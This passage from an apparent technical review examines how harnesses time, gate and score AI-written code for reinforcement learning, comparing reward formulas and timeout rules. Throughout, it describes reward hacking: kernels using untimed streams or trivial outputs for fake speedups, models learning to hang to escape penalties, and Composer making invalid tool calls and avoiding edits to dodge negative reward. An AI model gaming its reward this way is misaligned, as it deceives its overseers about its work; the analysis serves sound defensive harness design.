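6. The harness cuts the score to two decimal places, rounding towards 1, so that 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00. This removes apparent gains and losses of less than 1%.
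7. If the speedup is above 3, or more than twice the previous best, the harness measures it again on another GPU of the same type. It accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This catches rare glitches on a single GPU, which still occurred despite the other six steps.

The third step also protects best against the bias from picking a winner. After 130,000 rounds, little independent noise is left, so the luckiest of 16 equal kernels has almost no advantage. The seventh step alone would not be enough, because a lucky gain of 9% would rarely trigger a second measurement.

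The mean ratio is still biased, however. For two identical programs, the average ratio in each bucket has an expected value of exp(σ²), and the median of the seven averages is close to that. CUDA-L1's final evaluation averages the ratios from 20 minutes of runs and counts anything above 1.01 as a speedup. With 10% noise on both runtimes, an identical program would score exp(0.01), which is almost exactly 1.01. This bias could have affected only a minority of the results, since three-quarters of CUDA-L1's kernels scored 1.17 or more.

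The variance limit in the fourth step is also much stricter for fast kernels. A variance of 0.005 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is 7% of a speedup of 1 but only 0.7% of a speedup of 10. With the same relative noise, the harness would discard more evaluations of fast kernels. A limit on relative variation would be equally strict for all kernels.

None of the seven steps stops an exploit such as the untimed stream. It produces the same false speedup in every round and on both GPUs, so the result looks unusually reliable.

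The protocol is also slow. Timing 16 kernels for half an hour each occupies a GPU for eight hours, whereas KernelBench's 100 timed runs of a 4-millisecond kernel take less than half a second.

### Simulated time and instruction counts

A harness can eliminate timing noise by measuring simulated time instead of real time. Shypula and colleagues ran their programs in gem5, a detailed processor simulator, using a model based on Intel's Skylake design. The same program with the same input always takes the same simulated time, whatever else the real machine is doing. They needed more than 42.8 million simulations to label their dataset.

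Simulated time has no timing noise, so picking the fastest of several attempts doesn't favor a lucky measurement. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 achieved a mean speedup of 6.86 with eight attempts per program, compared with 3.66 for the human edits in the same test set. Both figures use simulated time, which makes the comparison more trustworthy than one based on ordinary timings.

Simulated times from gem5 are repeatable but not necessarily accurate. If gem5 underestimates how long an operation takes on a real chip, it makes the same error every time, and the model can learn to overuse that operation during training. Shypula and colleagues give no figure for how closely their simulated times match real hardware. Simulation is also slow, and they excluded tests that took longer than two minutes. Those tests often have the large inputs that best distinguish a fast algorithm from a slow one.

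A simulator also can't make up for weak tests. The team examined 120 of the optimised programs by hand and found 10 that were faster because they used smaller arrays. Such a program may fail on larger inputs that the tests did not include.

An alternative that takes less compute is to run the program on a real processor and count the instructions it executes, which Linux can do with a standard tool called perf. Peng and colleagues found that the count for a given program varied by only 0.003% to 0.005% between runs, about a thousandth of the variation in its runtime. If another job interrupts the program, the runtime grows but the program's own instruction count does not. Their metric, efficient@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k generated solutions is correct and needs fewer instructions than the best reference solution.

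They justify the substitution with a standard equation:

CPU time = instructions × clock cycles per instruction × time per cycle

The number of cycles per instruction depends on the program as well as the machine, although Peng and colleagues argue that only the instruction count depends on the program. Adding up a large matrix row by row takes about the same number of instructions as adding it up column by column. If the computer stores the matrix in rows, however, the column-by-column version keeps waiting for data from main memory and can be several times slower. The two versions would still score about the same on instruction count. A slower program can even score better than a faster one, since a few slow instructions may take longer than many fast ones.

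The evidence that instruction counts track runtime is strong but limited. Peng and colleagues found correlations between 0.96 and 1.00 on the four sets of problems they tested. Two of those sets have only one reference solution per problem, so their correlations are calculated across different problems. A program that sorts a million numbers takes more instructions and more time than one that adds two numbers, but a speed reward has to compare solutions to the same problem, where the differences are much smaller.

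Instruction counts also don't measure time spent waiting or time saved by running work in parallel. A program executes almost no instructions while it sleeps, so a sleeping program would score well, much as GenProg's did under a limit on processor time. Splitting a task across eight processor cores may cut the runtime considerably while slightly raising the total count. A CPU instruction count is useless for GPU kernels because it includes the instructions that launch a kernel but none that the GPU executes.

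## Time limits and the penalty for exceeding them

A harness can measure a program's runtime only if the program finishes. Some programs never do, and because of the halting problem, no general method can identify all of them in advance. The harness therefore stops any program that exceeds a time limit, which is called a timeout. The limit also caps how much GPU time hanging programs use during training. Under CUDA-L1's limit, which is 10 seconds for the invented matrix task, a group of 64 kernels that all hang uses nearly 11 minutes of GPU time.

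A program may time out because it contains an infinite loop, because it is correct but slow, or because a busy machine delayed it. If the limit is 0.5 seconds and a program normally takes 0.46, a delay of 50 milliseconds makes it time out. The timeout alone doesn't reveal the cause, but running the program again helps identify it. If the delay was temporary, the program will usually finish on the second attempt, and a slow but correct program will finish if the harness extends the limit far enough.

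### Recording the limit as the runtime

When a harness stops a program after 1 second, we know only that the full runtime would have been at least 1 second. Statisticians call such a value right-censored. Recording the limit as the runtime is the simplest way to handle it, but this can overstate the speedup. If the baseline takes 0.5 seconds, a program that never ends gets a speedup of 0.5/1 = 0.5, although its true speedup is zero. A correct program that takes 0.9 seconds gets only slightly more, 0.56.

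A correctness gate prevents this if it covers the test that timed out, since a stopped program has produced no answer to check. The error can still occur when a harness checks correctness on small inputs and measures speed on large ones, because a program can pass every correctness test, hang in the speed test and still receive the 0.5.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient Is LLM-Generated Code?*, found this mistake in two earlier benchmarks and designed a score that avoids it. Their benchmark, ENAMEL, consists of 142 Python problems with reference solutions that a human expert wrote to be as fast as possible. For inputs of a given size, a correct program's score is

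score = max(0, T − t) / (T − t_ref)

Here T is the time limit, t is the program's longest runtime on any test of that size, and t_ref is the reference's longest runtime. With a limit of 1 second and a reference time of 0.5 seconds, a program that takes 0.5 seconds scores 1, one that takes 0.75 seconds scores 0.5, and one that takes 0.9 seconds scores 0.2. The score reaches zero at the limit and stays there, so it does not depend on how much longer a program would have run past the limit.

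Qiu and colleagues include the time limit in their scoring formula and set it at a fixed multiple of the reference's longest runtime. A program that takes 1.5 times as long as the reference scores 0.5 if the multiple is 2, and 0.97 if it is 20. A generous limit therefore leaves little difference between the scores of a good program and a mediocre one.

A strict limit has the opposite problem: most programs may time out and all score zero. ENAMEL handles this by testing each program on several input sizes under the same limit. In a problem that asks for the nth Fibonacci number, the smallest inputs, with n up to 10, only check correctness, and even a naive recursive solution passes them. Inputs up to 30 suit a program that builds the sequence one number at a time, while inputs up to 9,000 and 10,000 need a method that takes a logarithmic number of steps in n. When a program times out at one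 size, the harness skips the larger sizes and scores them as zero. The final score is a weighted average over the sizes, so a slow but correct program can still get partial credit.

Many human solutions are also slow by this standard. Twenty-seven of the reference solutions that came with HumanEval+, an earlier collection of the same problems, exceeded ENAMEL's time limits. GPT-4 solved 83.1% of the problems correctly with one attempt each, but its average efficiency score was 0.454.

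### When a timeout costs less than a wrong answer

A reward for correctness alone also needs a value for timeouts. In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to solve maths word problems by writing programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. A program earned +1 for the correct answer, −0.1 for returning nothing within 5 seconds, −0.5 for a syntax error and −1 for a wrong answer.

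Suppose a model's answer to a problem is correct with probability p. The expected reward for giving that answer is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

This is above −0.1 only if p is greater than 0.45. A model that is less than 45% sure of its answer would therefore do better to write a program that never finishes. The same calculation works for any reward of this type:

break-even probability = (timeout reward − wrong reward) / (correct reward − wrong reward)

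Training can push the model in this direction even if the model cannot estimate its own chances of success. Suppose it writes four programs for a problem that it cannot solve. Three return wrong answers and one happens to loop forever, so the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and −0.1. GRPO, the training method that Pennino and colleagues used, gives each wrong answer an advantage of about −0.6 and the infinite loop an advantage of about +1.7. The update therefore reinforces the loop as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct answer in a group.

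Pennino and colleagues do not describe this behaviour in their results on the word problems. They attribute most failures there to programs that gave a predicate (Prolog's equivalent of a function) the wrong number of arguments or split up the arithmetic incorrectly. Their smaller models also often hardcoded values. In one setup, the largest model's share of problems solved within four attempts did fall during training, from 81.4% to 67.2%, but they attribute the drop to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without that penalty, and with a reward that took length into account, the share rose to 89.3%, which a model that had mostly learned to hang could not have reached. The paper's summary table of rewards also omits the −0.1, so the training runs may have used another value.

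Pennino and colleagues made the penalty for timeouts smaller than the one for syntax errors because they wanted the model to learn first to write code that runs. They could have kept that order and still removed the incentive to hang by giving neither syntax errors nor timeouts more reward than a wrong answer.

Penalizing a timeout much more than a wrong answer instead encourages quick guesses. If a correct answer earned +1, a wrong answer −0.1 and a timeout −1, a quick guess would earn more on average than a thorough search with less than a 45% chance of finishing, even if the search was always right when it finished. Equal penalties avoid both incentives, but a correct program that times out because the machine is busy then receives the same penalty as a wrong answer.

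### Cut-offs relative to the baseline

When programs are rewarded for speed, the reward they lose by exceeding the time limit depends on where the limit is set. Under the speedup reward that Li and colleagues use for CUDA-L1, a kernel that barely finishes within the limit of 1000 times the reference time earns 0.001, and a slightly slower one earns 0. This difference is so small that the limit has little influence on what the model learns.

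A tighter limit saves more computing time but removes more reward. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to speed up C++ programs from programming contests. During training, they stopped any rewrite that took more than three times as long as the original and gave it zero. A rewrite just inside this limit earned 0.33. They measured time in the gem5 simulator, so a busy machine could not cause a timeout. They tested all the rewrites of a program in a group on the same input, the largest test case available.

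Under the limit, a correct rewrite that is four times slower than the original gets the same reward as an incorrect one. This loses some information, since correct code is usually a better starting point than incorrect code. But a copy of the original earns 1, so a slow rewrite would have been a poor choice even without the limit.

Two standard training methods, GRPO and its close relative RLOO, taught the model to copy. Before training, 74.4% of its rewrites were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. After training, more than 98% passed the tests, and the average reward was just below 1. The limit probably contributed little to this. Without it, a program that it stopped could have earned at most 0.33, far less than a copy. Incorrect rewrites were a much bigger risk because they earned nothing at any speed.

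Ramasubramanian and colleagues' own method, TailRL, used the same cut-off and avoided the collapse. During training, it weights the answers in a group by dividing one unit of credit, at every possible reward level, among the answers that exceed that level. Suppose four rewrites earn 0, 1, 1 and 4. Three answers share the credit up to a reward of 1, so each gets 1/3, and the fastest rewrite gets all the credit between 1 and 4. Its total weight is 3.33, ten times that of each copy that earned 1, although its reward is only four times as high.

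With this method, the average reward during training rose to 2.92. On unseen programs, the best of 1,024 attempts was 7.7 times faster than the original on average, while the models trained with GRPO and RLOO never beat it. These results show that large speedups are possible with a limit of three times the baseline, but measuring the limit's effect would require runs that differ only in that limit.

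### One timeout among ten tests

When a harness runs several tests per program, its designer has to choose how a timeout on one test affects the program's score. Suppose a program is twice as fast as the baseline on nine tests and times out on the tenth. If the score is the mean speedup, the program gets 18/9 = 2 when the harness drops the tenth test and 18/10 = 1.8 when it counts that test as zero. If any timeout fails the whole program, the score is 0.

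These rules create different incentives. The table compares this program with one that finishes the tenth test at a speedup of 0.8, slower than the baseline.

| What the harness does with a timed-out test | Program that finishes at 0.8× | Program that hangs |
|---|---|---|
| Drops it from the average | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| Scores it as zero | 1.88 | 1.80 |
| Fails the whole program | 1.88 | 0 |

If the harness leaves timed-out inputs out of the average speedup, a program scores higher by hanging than by finishing on any input where its speedup would be below its average on the others. In an extreme case, a program that is five times faster on one easy input and hangs on the other nine scores 5. Hanging can also hide a wrong answer on a difficult input, because the harness has no output to check.

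Missing results cause a similar problem when models write tests instead of solutions. In *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) ask a model for five tests and divide the number of correct ones by five, even if the answer contains fewer. A model that writes only one test, and gets it right, scores 20% instead of 100%. Scoring a timeout as zero has the same effect on a speed reward because it keeps the number of tests in the average fixed.

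Scoring a timeout as zero is still lenient. In the example, a program that hangs on one input in ten earns 1.8, while a copy of the baseline earns only 1. *EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the strictest rule, giving a program an execution-time score of zero if it fails or times out on any test. The benchmark has 623 competitive programming problems with 100 tests each.

Under the strict rule, a single accidental timeout can make a correct program fail. If a busy machine gives each test an independent 1% chance of timing out, a correct program fails at least one of ten tests about 10% of the time and at least one of 100 tests about 63% of the time. Qing and colleagues reduce this risk by running each program in its own container on processor cores that no other test uses. A harness can also repeat any test that times out. If the second attempt has the same independent 1%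 chance of timing out, only about 1% of correct programs would fail a set of 100 tests. Repeating the test helps less if the machine stays busy, because both attempts may then be slow.

Chambon and colleagues allow a few timeouts in some training runs. In one version, a program that passes every correctness test can exceed the time limit on up to 10% of the speed tests. A wrong answer on a speed test still counts as a failure. The allowance keeps an occasional delay from failing a program, but a program that never finishes on the largest tenth of the inputs could also pass.

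Dropping tests is much safer if the harness decides which ones to drop before it runs the program. In another version, Chambon and colleagues removed every speed test that took human solutions 2 seconds or more on average, and applied a matching time limit to the rest. The program could not influence which tests counted, so hanging could not improve its average. For the smallest model, correctness stayed at 46.9%, while p_30, the share of solutions that are correct and about as fast as the quickest 30% of human submissions, rose from 9.3% to 17.4%.

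### Using the limit itself to reward speed

A time limit can provide the entire speed reward. The harness counts a program as successful if it gives the right answers in time, so it doesn't have to convert runtimes into scores. Chambon and colleagues tested several such limits on their 7-billion-parameter model. In the table, a "best 80%" limit takes the 80% of human solutions that rank highest overall and allows each test as much time as the slowest of them took on that test.

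| Time limit during training | Correct | p_50 | p_30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only, same tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| 2 seconds | 46.6% | 22.1% | 10.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% |
| Slowest of the best 80% of humans | 45.0% | 29.3% | 17.7% |
| Slowest of the best 50% | 45.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| Slowest of the best 20% | 39.2% | 26.6% | 16.4% |

The 0.5-second limit nearly doubled p_30, a gain of about 8 points, without reducing correctness. That gain is far larger than the uncertainty of a single training run, while the small rise in correctness is well within it. The 2-second limit had much less effect because 95% of speed-test runtimes on the training problems were already below 1.3 seconds.

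A fixed limit is easy to apply, but how strict it is depends on the problem and the machine. A limit of 0.5 seconds may be generous for a problem where most solutions run in 0.1 seconds, and impossible to meet for one where most take 2 seconds. On a machine half as fast, a program that used to take 0.3 seconds would take 0.6 and exceed the limit. Chambon and colleagues found that a limit of 0.1 seconds was too strict to be useful.

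Limits based on human runtimes should adapt better to each problem, and the limit from the best 80% did about as well as the fixed one. But setting a separate limit for each test, at a chosen percentile of the human runtimes on that test, worked much worse. Chambon and colleagues tried three percentiles and stopped all three runs halfway, after 5,000 updates. At that point, between 31.0% and 35.5% of the solutions were correct, compared with 42.9% in a similar run without these limits.

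The two kinds of human-based limit differ in how they treat a program that is slow on one test. Suppose one human solution takes 1 second on the first test and 3 on the second, and another takes 3 and 1. A limit of 2 seconds on each test stops both, although each is fast on one test and averages 2 seconds. Setting each test's limit to the slower of the two times makes it 3 seconds on both, and a program only slightly faster than either human solution passes. With dozens of tests, a good program is likely to be slower than most on at least one, so a limit based on the ranking of times on each test rejects many good programs.

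Correctness most likely fell because the model lost training signal. Most of these runs gave +1 to a solution that was correct and fast enough and −1 to any other. If all 16 solutions to a problem earn −1, they all match the group average, and the model learns nothing from them. If 10% of solutions normally succeed, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.9^16, or about 19%. If strict limits cut the success rate to 2%, that chance rises to 0.98^16, or about 72%. Even in groups with one success, the update penalizes correct but slow solutions as much as wrong ones.

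Chambon and colleagues report that they stopped the three runs because too many groups gave no signal and training had become too slow. They did not run an experiment that isolates this cause, but another result supports it. The same kind of limit, when used to evaluate trained models, separated them by only 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for their ranking against human solutions. A criterion that barely distinguishes good models from bad ones probably doesn't distinguish solutions well either. Timing noise may have weakened the signal further, since the limit for a short test can be a few milliseconds.

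Strictness alone does not explain the loss. In another run, Chambon and colleagues let the program finish, averaged its ranking over all the tests and required the average to be in the top 30%. Correctness was 46.2%, close to the result of ordinary training, and p_30 reached 19.1%, the best result for this model. Averaging lets a program make up for one slow test with good results on others.

### Discarded outcomes

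A harness may also exclude a failed run from the training data. This makes sense when a server crashes, because the model did not cause the failure. But if the model can cause a failure, it can do so to avoid a penalty.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, encountered this while training its coding model, Composer, partly on interactions with real users. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and the team originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that it never received a negative reward for them. The team fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as negative examples.

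Training can make discarded answers more likely even though it never uses them. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so when training repeatedly lowers the probability of honest attempts that fail, the total probability of other answers must rise. Those include the discarded answers, whose probability training never lowers directly. The model can therefore come to produce them more often without any plan to avoid the penalty. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's behaviour as deliberate, but they give no figures for how often it occurred and no evidence about the model's reasoning.

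The team found a similar pattern in how Composer edited code. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so code it did not write could not lower its score, and it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This behavior is harder to correct than a broken tool call because a question is often the right response to an unclear request. When monitoring showed that the model was editing less, the team changed the reward.

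A harness that discards timeouts as technical faults would also let a model avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by writing code that hangs. On the Prolog scale, if a discarded answer is worth 0, hanging is the better choice whenever the model is less than 50% sure of its answer. To distinguish technical faults from faults in the model's code, the harness could run the reference program on the same machine straight after a timeout. If the reference is also much slower than usual, the machine probably caused the timeout, and the harness can repeat the test. If the reference runs normally, the timeout should count against the model's program.

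### Training that does not wait for slow programs

Slow programs can also lose influence on training without reaching a time limit. Many training systems are asynchronous, meaning some machines run programs while another updates the model with whatever results have arrived. Results from quick programs can therefore affect the model before slow programs have finished.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, observed this while training a small language model to write machine learning code for data science competitions. The reward depended only on the quality of the predictions, yet in a text classification task the programs became much faster as training progressed. The model settled on a simple logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, while a slower random forest scored 0.65. The loss was small here, but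 the same bias could lower scores much more in a competition that requires hours of training.

Yang and colleagues explain the effect with a simple formula. In a period of length T, the number of results from one type of program is approximately

number of results = probability of the program × T / its runtime

Suppose the model writes a one-minute program and a ten-minute program equally often. In an hour, the formula gives 30 results from the quick program and 3 from the slow one, so the quick one contributes ten times as many updates. To cancel this difference, they multiply each update by the program's runtime. They also divide by the average runtime in the batch to keep the updates from becoming too large. They report that the model stopped favouring quick programs after this change.

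The formula assumes that the machines divide their time equally between the two programs. A machine that picks a new program whenever it finishes the last one would, in the long run, complete about as many slow programs as quick ones, because each is equally likely to come next. The bias would then come from slow programs timing out or returning results too late. In that case, multiplying by the runtime would overcorrect for slow programs that finish, and a program could gain influence by running longer than necessary.

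The bias favors programs that end quickly whether or not they work, including those that crash immediately, so it can be a problem even when the reward is for speed. Rules against using old data can strengthen the bias, because a slow program's result is more likely to arrive too late. Chambon and colleagues have such a rule, but their tests usually take a few seconds at most, so it probably made little difference to their results. It would matter more for tasks in which a single run takes hours.

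Training can avoid favouring quick programs within a group by waiting until every program has finished or timed out, which GRPO requires anyway to calculate the group's average reward. But a single slow program can then delay the other 15, and a shorter time limit reduces that delay only by stopping more programs that might have been correct.

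## Combining correctness and speed into one reward

After a harness has tested and timed a program, it has to combine the results into one number. The formula determines whether a slow correct program beats a fast wrong one, and how much more a tenfold speedup earns than a twofold one. The simplest option is a weighted sum, or additive blend:

reward = w × correctness + (1 − w) × speed

Suppose the reward is w × correctness + (1 − w) × speed, where correctness is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and speed is the share of the baseline's runtime that the program saves, from 0 to 1. If w is 0.5, a program that instantly returns a wrong answer gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A correct program that is no faster than the baseline gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Both get the same reward, although the first is useless and takes no skill to write.

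A larger w puts correct programs ahead but still rewards fast wrong answers. With w at 0.8, the slow correct program earns 0.8 and the instant wrong answer earns 0.2. But if the model can't yet write a correct program for a task, 0.2 is the most it can earn, and training will teach it to give wrong answers quickly.

The models in *Afterburner* (2025) take a problem, an existing solution and its measured performance, and write a more efficient version. Each new round starts from the best version so far. Chambon and colleagues describe the training reward as a sum of scores for format, correctness and efficiency. They report that this training improved efficiency but also raised the share of solutions slower than every human reference from 0.33% to 7.33%. The additive formula may not be the cause, because the share would also rise if some solutions that used to fail became correct but very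 slow.

### Gates and pass marks

A correctness gate gives wrong programs the lowest reward, however fast they run. In one version that Chambon and colleagues tested, a wrong program earns −1 and a correct one earns between 0 and 1, depending on how its running time ranks against those of human solutions. They call this a 50/50 split because correctness accounts for half of the range from −1 to 1 and speed for the other half.

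A stricter reward uses a single pass mark, giving a program +1 if it is correct and its average speed rank is within the fastest 30% of human solutions, and −1 otherwise.

Chambon and colleagues compared these formulas on Qwen 2.5 7B, using the same problems and number of updates for each. The last column shows p_30, the share of solutions that are correct and about as fast as the quickest 30% of human submissions.

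| Reward | Correct | p_30 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, same tests | 46.9% | 9.3% |
| Single pass mark | 46.2% | 19.1% |
| Gate with continuous speed (50/50 split) | 47.6% | 12.7% |
| Additive blend | 35.8% | 15.1% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% |

By the reported error estimates, a difference between two single runs is unlikely to be chance if it exceeds about 2 points for correctness or 1.6 for p_30. By that standard, the pass mark doubled p_30 with no clear loss of correctness, while the additive blend lowered correctness by about 11 points. With speed as the only goal, the model stopped producing any correct solutions. In a second set of runs, which used a 2-second test filter instead of rankings, the pass mark again beat the additive blend on both measures, and speed alone again scored zero.

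Chambon and colleagues blame the additive blend's poor result on the partial credit it gives to fast but wrong code. The figures fit this explanation. The additive model wrote much more wrong code than the model trained with the pass mark, but its correct solutions were about as likely to reach the p_30 standard (about 42%, or 15.1 out of 35.8, compared with 41%).

The gap between the pass mark and the continuous gate is harder to explain. Chambon and colleagues believe that thresholds filter out some timing noise before it reaches the model. With a threshold, a program whose true rank is the 10th percentile gets +1 whether the harness places it at the 8th or the 12th, whereas a continuous reward changes with every measurement.

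However, noise is probably only part of the reason. Ranks in this setup moved by about 3 percentile points between measurements, which would change the continuous reward by only about 0.03. Near the pass mark, a threshold amplifies noise. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3 points, a program whose true rank is the 31st percentile passes about 37% of the time, and each mistaken pass raises its reward by 2.

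The pass mark also gives a much stronger incentive to write fast code. Under the continuous gate, speeding up a program from the 60th percentile to the 30th earns an extra 0.3, while turning a wrong program into a correct one of median speed earns 1.5. With the pass mark, the same speedup earns an extra 2. When Chambon and colleagues reduced speed's share of the continuous reward to a third and then a quarter, p_30 fell from 12.7% to 10.7% and then 10.4%, so the size of the incentive matters.

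They also tried a gate that replaced the continuous speed score with a yes-or-no one, which reached 47.6% for correctness and 17.8% for p_30. A threshold therefore helps even when correct but slow programs keep some credit. The cause is still unclear, since the threshold both filters noise and concentrates the speed reward on one large step. Repeating the comparison with simulated running times, which have no noise, could separate the two effects.

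A threshold also gives a solution in the fastest 1% the same reward as one that barely makes the fastest 30%, so it stops training the model to write faster code once the model passes reliably. This model was far from passing reliably, and the threshold still gave better results than the continuous gate at the top-10% standard (6.0% against 4.2%).

A more immediate problem is that the model learns nothing from many groups, because every attempt in them gets the same reward. Under yes-or-no speed rewards, this could happen in 40–50% of groups early in training, usually because every solution failed. Over whole runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary correctness training skipped 25% of batches for this reason, and training with the pass mark skipped about 32%. For CWM, a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, the pass mark reduced skipped batches. CWM often solved an easy problem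 in all 16 attempts, and the speed requirement gave those attempts different rewards.

The designer also has to choose a pass mark. Requiring a solution to rank among the fastest 80% of human solutions gave a p_30 of 11.7%, compared with 18.4% for the fastest 50% and 19.1% for the fastest 30%. Setting these marks requires many human solutions to each problem, which KernelBench lacks.

The best formula may also depend on the model. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the pass mark reached 55.7% for correctness and 24.2% for p_30, while a gate that sorted ranks into buckets reached 59.6% and 21.8%. On CWM, the additive blend nearly matched the pass mark, with 68.3% and 31.0% against 70.2% and 30.9%. A model that solves most problems can gain less reward from fast wrong code, which may explain why the additive blend lowered correctness so little on CWM.

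### Caps, logarithms and expert solutions

Kernel harnesses usually compare a program with one baseline, so their rewards use the speedup. A plain speedup has no upper limit. Li and colleagues reported speedups of up to 120× for CUDA-L1, and a program that tampers with the timer can produce any value. A reward of 120 can outweigh the others in its group, whether or not the speedup is genuine.

Liu and colleagues count speedups only up to 3×. They say the cap keeps rare timing errors from producing huge rewards, and that current models seldom exceed 3× on these tasks. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* uses the same cap for HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. The lab's training made kernels compile and pass tests more often, but substantial speedups over PyTorch remained difficult, so few kernels probably reached the cap without reward hacking.

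Capping the speedup score reduces the reward for an exploit but doesn't remove the incentive to use it. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged scored a speedup of 374. Under this cap it would score 3, which is still the highest possible speedup score. The cap also removes the incentive to improve a kernel that already runs three times as fast as the baseline.

A logarithm reduces large speedups more gradually. Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, use one in CudaPerf, a system that translates C or PyTorch programs into CUDA. For a correct program, the speed reward is

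speed reward = log₂(speedup), limited to the range from −0.5 to 4

Each doubling of speed adds 1 to the reward, so speedups of 2×, 4× and 16× give rewards of 1, 2 and 4. The reward stays at 4 for speedups above 16× and at −0.5 for those below about 0.7×. CudaPerf also subtracts half the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the running times divided by their mean), which penalizes kernels with erratic running times.

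Taking the logarithm also reduces the bias from noisy timings. For two identical programs with log-normal timing errors, the average measured speedup is greater than 1, but the average of its logarithm is exactly 0. Without the limits on its range, the reward would therefore not favour noisy programs. The limits reintroduce a slight upward bias when the noise is large, because they cut off unlucky measurements sooner than lucky ones.

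Even on a logarithmic scale, a speedup of 2 may be easy on one task and impossible on another. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, address this with expert solutions. They measure how much of the gap between the baseline and the expert's program the model closes:

share of gap = (baseline time − candidate time) / (baseline time − expert time), limited to the range from 0 to 1

If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds, the expert's program takes 4 and the candidate takes 7, the candidate has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. Jing and colleagues add 0.16 for beating the baseline and 0.10 for matching or beating the expert, so the maximum reward is 1.26. Every correct program receives at least 0.15, even if it is slower than the baseline.

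The 0.16 bonus ensures that small improvements over the baseline earn extra reward. Without it, every program that closed less than 15% of the gap would earn the same 0.15. A correct program that just misses the baseline's time still earns 0.15, and one that just beats it earns slightly more than 0.16, so the reward rises by only about 0.01 at the baseline.

The gap formula depends on a good expert solution and a wide enough gap between the baseline and expert runtimes. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the expert's program takes 9.8, a timing error of 0.1 milliseconds changes the score by 0.5. Jing and colleagues measure each runtime only once during training, so tasks with narrow gaps could add a lot of noise. They acknowledge that the method needs a meaningful gap.

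The table compares the formulas on four invented programs. The baseline takes 10 milliseconds, the expert's program takes 2.5, and the pass mark is a speedup of 1.5. The wrong program fails every test.

| Reward | Wrong, instant | Correct, 0.5× | Correct, 2× | Correct, 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal additive blend | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Gate with plain speedup | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 20.00 |
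| Gate with cap (1 + speedup up to 3) | 0 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Limited logarithm (Mahmud and colleagues) | −2.00 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Share of expert gap (Jing and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Single pass mark | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The row for Mahmud and colleagues leaves out the penalty for erratic runtimes and a learned score for the code's structure.

### Partial credit for failed programs

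Formulas also differ in how they treat failures. If every wrong program earns the same reward, a group of failures gives the model no signal for how to improve. Some designers therefore give more reward to programs that get closer to success, but they then have to order the rewards carefully.

In CudaPerf, a program that doesn't compile gets a reward of −3. One that compiles but fails some tests gets −2 times the share of tests it fails, so failing one test in five gives −0.4. A correct program that runs at 0.7× the baseline's speed or slower gets −0.5, which is lower than the incorrect program's reward. The two rewards are equal when the correct program runs at 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76×, the baseline's speed. If the incorrect program fails one test in ten, it gets −0.2, and the break-even speed rises to 0.87×.

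CudaPerf's learned structural score could reverse this order for some programs. A small network, trained to tell the fastest quarter of kernels for each task from the slowest, computes the score from features of the code, such as memory access patterns and the number of threads per block. But the score doesn't measure whether the output is correct. Lowering the penalty for slow correct programs, or raising it for any failed test, would fix the order directly.

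Jing and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every failure a lower reward than the minimum for a correct program. An answer with no usable code gets −0.05, code that doesn't compile gets 0, a crash gets 0.05 and a wrong output gets 0.10. They trained Qwen3-32B with several versions of the reward and tested the resulting models on 306 unseen tasks.

| Reward during training | Correct | Average share of expert gap closed |
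|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| Runtime only | 37.9% | 24.7% |
| Full reward | 54.6% | 38.6% |
| Full reward without credit for failures | 39.5% | 24.2% |
| Full reward without the bonus for matching the expert | 39.9% | 25.1% |

The full reward did best, and its advantage was greater for speed than for correctness. After training with the full reward, 15% of correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with 37% after training for correctness alone. Replacing the experts' solutions with correct solutions from GPT-5.4 gave 50.3% and 36.5%, so the method may be useful where expert code is unavailable.

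The results for the separate components are less convincing. Removing the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert reduced correctness by almost 15 points, about as much as removing all credit for failures. Such a small bonus, which only the fastest correct programs receive, seems unlikely to affect correctness that much. Differences between training runs may explain some of the drop, and Jing and colleagues say their comparison can't establish that each component is necessary.

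Partial credit worked less well for Baronio and colleagues when they trained Kevin. When they rewarded kernels for compiling or running, the model focused on that step and produced kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. Their final reward gives incorrect kernels no immediate credit. The model revises each kernel over four turns, and each attempt also receives 40% of the next attempt's score, 16% of the one after that, and so on.

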